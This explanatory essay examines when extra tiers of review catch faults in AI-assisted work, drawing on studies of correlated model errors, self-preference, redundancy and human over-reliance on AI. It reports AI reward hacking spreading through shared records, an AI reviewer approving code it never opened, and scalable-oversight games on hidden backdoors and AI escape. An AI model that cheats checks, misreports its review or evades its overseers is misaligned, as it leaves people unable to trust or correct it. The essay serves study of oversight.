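Each rule is cautious, but together they let one malfunctioning verifier block every proof. Twelve proofs reached the verifiers, and the Claude verifier returned no usable verdict on ten of them, eight times because the software could not extract an answer and twice because the connection to the model failed. The system could not have accepted any of those ten proofs, even if it was correct. It did not flag the problem and recorded the failures as ordinary rejections. Xu and colleagues suspect that their software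 misread Claude's responses but have not confirmed this.

The login case contains the opposite mistake. An AI reviewer posted "no problems found" without opening anything, so a missing judgement counted as approval. Counting a missing judgement as rejection is safer for any single proof, but it still hides that nobody judged the work. A system needs a third result, "no verdict", which alerts the operator.

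The verifiers that did work disagreed. Gemini approved three purported proofs that the answer was 2/3, and GPT rejected all three. Had Gemini been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. No expert has examined those proofs. Xu and colleagues also did not run Gemini twice on the same proof, and a second run might have raised the same objections as GPT.

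Cemri and colleagues (2025) had already named both kinds of failure. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they studied more than 1,600 records of AI agents working together in seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The Claude verifier's missing verdicts are an example of "no or incomplete verification". A verifier that examines a bad proof and passes it commits "incorrect verification". The two failures need different remedies, since an alarm would have exposed the missing verdicts but would not make a lenient verifier stricter. A good objection can also have no effect, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces some failures to agents that agreed too early or ignored corrections.

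The verifiers' objections then entered later work. The system kept a library of proved statements for its agents to reuse, which a model collected from the verifiers' reviews as well as from the proofs. In one entry, balancing two quantities "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". The arithmetic is correct, but a verifier had written it to show that a proof's figures were inconsistent, and in the library it looked like an established fact about the problem.

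Of the 93 statements added to the library, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs, and the system later passed 21 of those to agents looking for help. Most went to a run that had never sent a proof to the verifiers. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the entries misled anyone, and some were true but useless. Still, the entries show how a sound objection can lose its meaning when a system stores it without recording what the reviewer was objecting to.

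### What agents do after seeing an accepted cheat

An approval can also change how other agents work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were instructed not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

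Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Software, not a reviewer, accepted those cheats. It accepted any code that passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. The 94% therefore measures what happens after a false acceptance, not how often AI reviewers make one. The figure also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

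In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) went on to cheat. Detecting the cheats was not enough to contain them, because cheating was the only way to pass the test and agents could learn how to do it from the record. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record but has not tested this.

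The timing of an objection made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents cheated. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so withdrawing an approval undid only part of its effect.

The cheating partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass, so the rates in ordinary work are probably much lower. But a false approval can do more harm than letting one faulty item through if it makes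 the next items worse.

### When a model reviews its own work

The reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected nearly every cheat, even though it was the same model as the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna. But code written to fit a particular test is fairly easy to recognise, and a model may be more likely to accept its own subtler mistakes. This matters in practice because nearly half of LeadDev's respondents worked in organisations that relied on AI agents to review their own code.

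In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. The researchers measured bias for each answer by subtracting the place its own model gave it from the average place the other seven gave it. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model put it first, the bias was three places.

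All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, which suggests the models respond to something in the answers themselves, such as style or a preferred kind of evidence. Because the method compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not score as biased just for writing good answers. But doctors had not finished their own blind review, so the study cannot show which rankings were closer to the truth.

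Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence that models favor their own answers has a simpler explanation. A model judging its own wrong answer is judging a question it could not solve, so it may only be guessing. They repeated four earlier studies but replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On one set of open-ended tasks, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own inferior answer 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' inferior answers. Across the four studies, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

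Other work also suggests a smaller self-preference effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, found no strong sign that its AI judges went easier on their own model families. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained mainly where the judge had itself failed the task.

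A model that could not solve a problem is a poor judge of its own solution, whether it is biased or merely ignorant. For someone relying on its sign-off, the cause matters less than the result. All six medical-image models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for each model's leniency and the plausibility of its errors. Ignorance could still explain some of this difference, because a model may know the answer to a question that another model got wrong.

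Jin and colleagues also had the models answer each question again without seeing their first answer. Although this meets the definition of an independent check, the models repeated the same error 79% of the time when their first answer was wrong. Hiding a colleague's answer removes an important influence on a human checker, but a second copy of a model has the same training as the first.

Reviewing in a new session does remove one problem, which is that models judge code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ratings of the same code in that conversation and in a new one. When one piece of code passed its tests and another failed, models rated the working code higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% to 92% of the time in the original one. In one setting, models were five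 times as likely to approve unsafe code when it appeared to be their own earlier work. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A company that uses one model to both write and review code should therefore at least start the review in a new session.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using another company's model as the reviewer may not make the check independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

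| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The widely quoted 60% agreement comes from the 71 models on HELM, where each question had three wrong options. Agreement on Hugging Face is lower, but it is a larger multiple of chance because most of those questions had nine wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

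These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that a second reviewer will miss what the first one missed. Also, a reviewer who approves or rejects can fail on a faulty item only by approving it, so the relevant measure is how often the second reviewer approves faulty items that the first approved.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to measuring that. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with a known preferred response. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no link and 1 would mean that they always erred together. For two judges with the same error rate p and an error correlation r, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is:

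p + r × (1 − p)

If each judge errs 8% of the time (p) and the correlation between their errors is 0.56 (r), a second judge errs in about 60% of the cases where the first does. If their errors were independent, it would be 8%. Kim and colleagues' 60% measures something different, so the match is a coincidence.

Newer models probably share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 among five small open models, which were right about two-thirds of the time. However, neither study followed models over time, and mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong, and this happens most often with the most accurate models.

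How often models make the same mistakes also depends on the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks. A team therefore has to measure whether its models fail independently on its own kind of work, rather than infer it from another study or from the models having different makers.

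### What would settle the question of independence

Correlations as far apart as 0.12 and 0.82 suggest that independence between models is a matter of degree. Yin (2026), however, argues in *Grading the Graders* that another model's answer is an outside opinion but not an independent one, because both models produce errors in the same way. For Yin, a check must rest on something like a measurement or the result of running a program. That argument is still a good reason to prefer such evidence where it exists.

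To test whether two reviewers fail independently, we can give them the same faulty items, hide each one's verdict from the other, and count how many of the faults missed by the first are also missed by the second. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty items and each reviewer misses 200. If they fail independently, the second should miss about 40 of the 200 that the first missed. If it misses 120, they tend to miss the same faults, even though each still catches 80% overall. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers stopped 15% of the commands that an AI classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The testers were therefore more likely to miss a command if the classifier had also missed it, perhaps because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

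*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of AI reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors, all apparently produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models differed, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also had to discard one batch of results and could not verify the records of the other same-model reviews.

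A convincing test would compare a second review by the same model with a review by a different model that is equally good at finding faults. It would use faults that neither model had written or chosen, and include sound work so that a reviewer could not succeed by rejecting everything. It should also separate blind spots the two models share from questions that mislead nearly every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers would match even without a shared blind spot.

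The test would have to be large. Researchers need roughly 100 faults that the first reviewer missed to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often the second reviewer misses them too. Getting that many takes 1,000 faulty items if the first reviewer misses one in ten, and 5,000 if it misses one in fifty.

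## When another tier of review adds protection

A second reviewer usually catches something the first did not, even if the two tend to miss the same faults. How much the second reviewer adds depends on how much their misses overlap and on whether either checks less because the other is there.

### The share of faults that both reviewers miss

Suppose one reviewer misses a share m₁ of faulty items and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, a share m₁ × m₂ gets past both. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faulty items would together let through 4%.

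If their misses have a correlation of r, the figure is higher. The covariance of two events is the chance that both happen minus the chance we would expect if they were independent, which here is m₁m₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two events, and an event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

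When each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the square root is 0.16. At r = 0.5, both miss the same 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% of faults, three times as many as if their misses were independent. At r = 1, both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are so easy that nobody misses them, and two reviewers each independently miss 40% of the rest. Each reviewer misses 20% of all faults, and both miss 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

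Engineers have often multiplied failure rates as if backups were independent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why this is attractive. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two independent ones have a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together, and engineers can claim that rate without running the enormous number of tests needed to demonstrate it. But the assumption can be badly wrong. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software had produced a number too big for it to handle, and the rocket broke up.

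Adding a second reviewer can also mean rejecting more sound work. If either reviewer can block an item and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound items, together they reject between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often they wrongly reject the same items.

The share of faults that both reviewers miss can never exceed the lower of their two miss rates. So if nobody's effort changes, adding a reviewer cannot let more faults through.

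### When two reviewers catch less than one

Now suppose a reviewer who catches 80% of faults when working alone catches a quarter fewer when sharing the task, so two reviewers catch 60% each. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, people who expected no individual feedback showed a drop of that size. If the reviewers' misses are independent, both miss 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4). Together they catch 84%, so doubling the reviewing staff catches four more faults in every hundred than one reviewer working alone.

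With a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one person:

| | Each reviewer catches | Together, independent misses | Together, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | – | – |
| Two, with full effort | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Two, with a quarter less detection | 60% | 84% | 72% |

At the lower level of effort, the pair catches fewer errors than a single reviewer once the correlation between their misses exceeds about 0.17. Even if their misses were independent, the pair would catch fewer errors than one person if sharing cut each reviewer's detection rate by more than about 31%.

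These losses arise only if the first reviewer relaxes too.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument against adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure because one guard's failure could disable the others, guards could leave the work to each other, and managers who felt protected could take more risks.

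Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's illustration of the first danger. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing (far too high, but easy to calculate with), the chance of losing the plane would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis in deciding to put two engines on its 777.

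An extra tier of review can also lead reviewers in the other tiers to stop checking. In the login case, the human reviewer might have opened the file if the AI reviewer had not posted a clean result.

For the second danger, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Bunn compared it with milder versions, in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. If guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

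| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the milder versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero. But there was no public data on how quickly it falls. Bunn also said that extra guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. But if a facility gets extra cover by making the same guards work longer hours, they get tired. A software team that adds a second tier of review without hiring anyone has the same problem, because its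 reviewers have twice as much to read.

Sagan's example of the third danger is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before the launch, managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second ring. The cold had affected both rings. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of known risks, so the backup may not have been decisive. In code review, the equivalent would be a developer submitting an agent's work without reading it because two people will look at it later.

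*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three dangers. Adding guards lowered security when it also added infiltrators, and shirking lowered it further. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulated managers responded to falling security by hiring more guards. Organisations that add a tier of review after every failure could fall into the same pattern. However, the simulation cannot show how strong Sagan's mechanisms are in practice, because Ghaffarzadegan built them into the equations.

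It can be hard to tell from a real failure which danger was responsible. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the fault got through partly because so many people were checking. If 100 people had each had an independent 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been less than 1%. So their misses were probably correlated, or most of them never examined the switches, and either could have happened without anyone loafing.

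### A chain of overseers

Nested scalable oversight, a proposal for supervising very capable AI systems, uses tiers differently. People use a weak model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

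When two reviewers check the same item, a fault gets through only if both miss it. But a chain where each model oversees the next fails if any step fails, because a model that has escaped its overseer's control cannot be trusted to oversee another. The chance that the chain succeeds is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step.

Engels and colleagues treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

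1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. The Elo gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final system it is meant to help control.

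Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, but it also adds more games that the overseers have to win. Suppose the total gap is 800 points, and a game favours the overseer by 600 points when the two sides have the same general rating. If game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, each overseer in a chain of n steps has an advantage of 600 − 800/n points:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
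|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are best here. If the game did not favour the overseer, one step would be best, because a longer chain would require the overseer to win several games it would probably lose.

Engels and colleagues had models play four games, then used the results to calculate the best chain for each. With a gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

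| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposing ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but its judge would be right half the time just by guessing. In all four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap grew.

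In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those from weaker opponents.

These figures are not forecasts for real systems. The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains by assuming that no step affected the others. They also instructed models to act as adversaries, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. The models date from early 2025 or before.

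The games also leave out changes in the overseer's effort. A model that plays the monitor in Wargames is told to stop an escape, and the other side always attempts one. A person who watches a well-behaved system may see nothing wrong for months. The calculation assumes that an overseer works as hard in a long chain as in a single game, an assumption that loafing undermines when people share a task.

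### The person who decides last

The top reviewer usually sees work that has already passed the tiers below, so the easy faults are gone and the work often comes with a recommendation. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged a model's answers, knowing that the model was usually right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

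In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. Asked directly, the model got three of the four right. Before the discussion, half the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers. Those who had not read the arguments finally got 69% right, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who had read them got 73%. The arguments seemed to help most on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

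The second study gave people more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested they look into. The group with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for the group without it.

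After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what we already believe. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, since a search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. But that evidence is much weaker if the searcher would not have recognised a contradiction.

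Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and got 73% right. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, a person and the model would agree on about 62% of questions, and about 89% of those shared answers would be right. Their disagreements would also show which questions needed an expert. An organisation loses that benefit if it shows people the model's answer first. The benefit would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because some questions are hard for both people and models. The group was also tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

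Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy works while people know things the model does not, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on anything else.

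Recchia and colleagues themselves say that results from such simple methods reveal little about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

### What a verdict leaves out

A tier that reports only "approved" or "rejected" discards information the next tier could use. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the loss for nine AI workers that each vote yes or no and are wrong 20% of the time. The workers are in three groups of three, and each group's leader reports to a supervisor.

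If each leader reports only their group's majority, the supervisor reaches the wrong verdict 3.02% of the time. If the leaders report how many workers voted yes, the error rate falls to 1.96%, the same as if the supervisor had seen all nine votes. The counts help because most groups can favor yes even when most workers don't. For example, if the groups cast two, two and no yes votes, two of the three majorities are yes, although only four of the nine workers voted yes.

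Vote counts help much less when the workers rely on the same bad evidence. Krishnamaneni assumes this happens in 10% of cases and that workers are then wrong 80% of the time. The error rate rises to 12.42% when leaders report only the majority and 11.57% when they report vote counts. A count doesn't show that all nine workers read the same faulty document, so leaders would also need to report where the evidence came from.

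Shared evidence also affects which verdicts most need a second look. In this example, checking close votes first works better than checking the same number of cases at random. But if shared bad evidence makes workers wrong 90% of the time instead of 80%, checking close votes first does worse than random checking. Nine workers misled this way are all wrong about 39% of the time, while nine who judge independently are all right only about 13% of the time. As a result, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and it is best to check unanimous verdicts first.

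Approvals can mislead in the same way as the imaginary votes in these calculations. If the AI reviewer in the login case had reported "opened 0 of 1 changed files" instead of "no problems found", both people would have known that nobody had checked the file.

When reviewers in lower tiers disagree, they can tell the tier above why. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two strong models that had given different answers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could change its answer. A weaker model then judged the result and chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate in which neither side could concede.

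That improvement does not necessarily mean the judge checked better. When the two models agree, the judge has little reason to reject their answer, and Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that accuracy then depends mainly on the stronger models. If the models agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge will probably accept it. The method also assumes the models are honest, so it does not protect against two models that agree to deceive the judge.

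### Repeating a check or checking something else

An organisation can give two reviewers different jobs instead of having both look for the same faults. Suppose one checks only a program's logic and the other checks only its permissions and settings. Because each has less to look for, each might catch 85% of the faults in their own area. If every fault belongs to one of the two areas, they catch 85% overall. That is slightly better than the earlier pair who each caught 60% independently, and much better than the same pair with a correlation of 0.5, who together caught 72%.

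Separate jobs also make it harder for reviewers to leave the work to someone else, because neither can assume a colleague will cover their area. But both reviewers miss any fault outside their areas. If 20% of faults fall outside both, the two specialists catch only 68%. In the login case, the configuration file was outside the AI reviewer's area, and the human reviewer did not know that they alone now had to check it. Organisations that divide the work therefore have to tell each reviewer what the others will not check.

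Different checks can also share a weakness. Downer describes the DC-10 airliner, which had three separate hydraulic systems with their own pumps and differently designed power sources. In 1989, an engine exploded and the debris cut all three. Two reviewers with different jobs can likewise miss the same error if both rely on the author's description of the work, so at least one of them should start from the original requirements or run the program.

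One person can also replace a large check with several small ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when this is worthwhile. In one example, a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, and a person can either redo the whole calculation or run a few quick randomised tests on the result. If each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong result, five tests will miss one at most about 3% of the time.

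Each extra test also gives the person another chance to reject a correct result by mistake. If they do each test correctly 98% of the time, a correct result passes all five tests about 90% of the time and passes ten about 82%. Their accuracy may also fall with more tests, because they have less time for each and get tired. Zhang and colleagues find that small checks can meet a target for both kinds of error when one large check cannot, as long as splitting the work makes each check easy enough to make up for having less time to do it.

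Their guarantee applies only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. A randomised arithmetic test can have that property, but a reviewer's question about whether a design seems sensible usually does not. Their simulations used a model in place of the human checker, so they do not show how accurately people would perform the small checks.

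## Whether training, pay and accountability restore checking

Extra reviewers and smaller checks help catch faults only if the reviewers do the checking. Someone who approves a faulty item may have been unwilling to look for the fault or unable to find it. If unwillingness is the problem, reviewers should catch more faults when they gain from being right. Pay should help much less if their attention lapses without their noticing, or if they don't know enough to recognise the fault.

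### Checking figures from emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure to accept or flag as wrong. The researchers had chosen these figures by hand but presented them as an AI's extractions from the tables. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where most of the presented figures were wrong.

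The experiment varied three things independently:

- **Early AI quality:** the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- **Required corrections:** half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure, while the others only had to flag it.
- **Pay:** half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Whether people had just seen three wrong figures in a row or three right ones made no clear difference to how well they caught later wrong figures.

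The bonus didn't help either, though it was a weak incentive. It was worth an average of 7.5p per person, about 4% of the £1.95 everyone earned for the task, and some participants may have thought they couldn't reach the top 10%. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

The kinds of error participants missed support that suggestion. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Wrong figures were common, so rarity cannot explain these misses. Many participants probably looked at the table and did not understand what they saw.

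Effort still mattered, as people who had to type in a correction flagged fewer figures. They therefore accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, so accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The likely reason is that the requirement made answering "incorrect" more work, while "correct" still took one click. Survey researchers have long known that people learn to give whichever answer avoids a follow-up question. Some participants may also have doubted a figure but accepted it because they couldn't work out the right one. Many review systems likewise let reviewers approve with a click but require them to explain a rejection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those it flags. That would make objecting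 easier, but it might also bring back some of the false alarms.

### Why sceptics caught more errors

About 44% of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, however, and those errors mattered unusually little in the experiment. A sceptic might catch 10 percentage points more of the faulty items than an enthusiast, but wrongly reject 5 points more of the sound ones. If most items were faulty, the sceptic would be more accurate. In a queue of 1,000 items with 20 faults, though, the sceptic would catch two more faults and raise 49 more false alarms. An organisation that chooses sceptical reviewers should therefore expect more objections, but not necessarily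 better judgement.

### Pay and feedback against a faulty chatbot

Stronger incentives had a larger effect in a series of experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

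In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Since people without the chatbot solved nearly half the puzzles, many of those who followed a wrong answer could probably have found the right one themselves.

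The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This made them worse at solving puzzles alone but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72% with the limit, 75% without it). People with unlimited time mostly did not use it to check the chatbot. Giving reviewers more time may therefore do little by itself to increase checking if they can already see an AI's answer.

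In the third experiment, 450 people either got no bonus or earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. The bonus group also learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
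| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed wrong advice 58% of the time.

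People given the bonus and feedback also became better at solving puzzles alone, so some of their improvement had nothing to do with resisting the chatbot. The share of puzzles people solved was lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, by 12 percentage points without the bonus and feedback and by 19 points with them. The unaided figures come from just one puzzle per person, so the wider gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot.

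We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money, because Shaw and Nave always combined it with feedback. The feedback showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, and so was the obvious answer. Reviewers at work rarely learn so quickly whether they were right. Across the three experiments, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to accept a wrong answer, and so were people who enjoyed effortful thinking. This suggests that both the ability and the willingness to think carefully matter.

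### Pay without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that almost always answered them wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

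In a study of 843 people, those who could consult the AI did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions without the payments and 4.5 with them. The payments raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8%. People offered the same payments but no AI declined 41% of the questions. Money alone therefore reduced reliance on the AI only a little. With so few right answers, the people who used the AI would have earned more by declining every question.

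These participants could not check the AI's answer against the film, so they had to judge whether they knew enough to answer. A reviewer who does not understand some code faces a similar choice. The study suggests that an AI's verdict makes such a reviewer less likely to say "I can't judge this", even when a wrong approval costs money.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to how accurately people rated answers. People working alone were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% with it, while those given evidence gathered by an AI were 73.3% accurate without it and 72.4% with it. The bonus did not appear to reduce over-reliance on the AI either.

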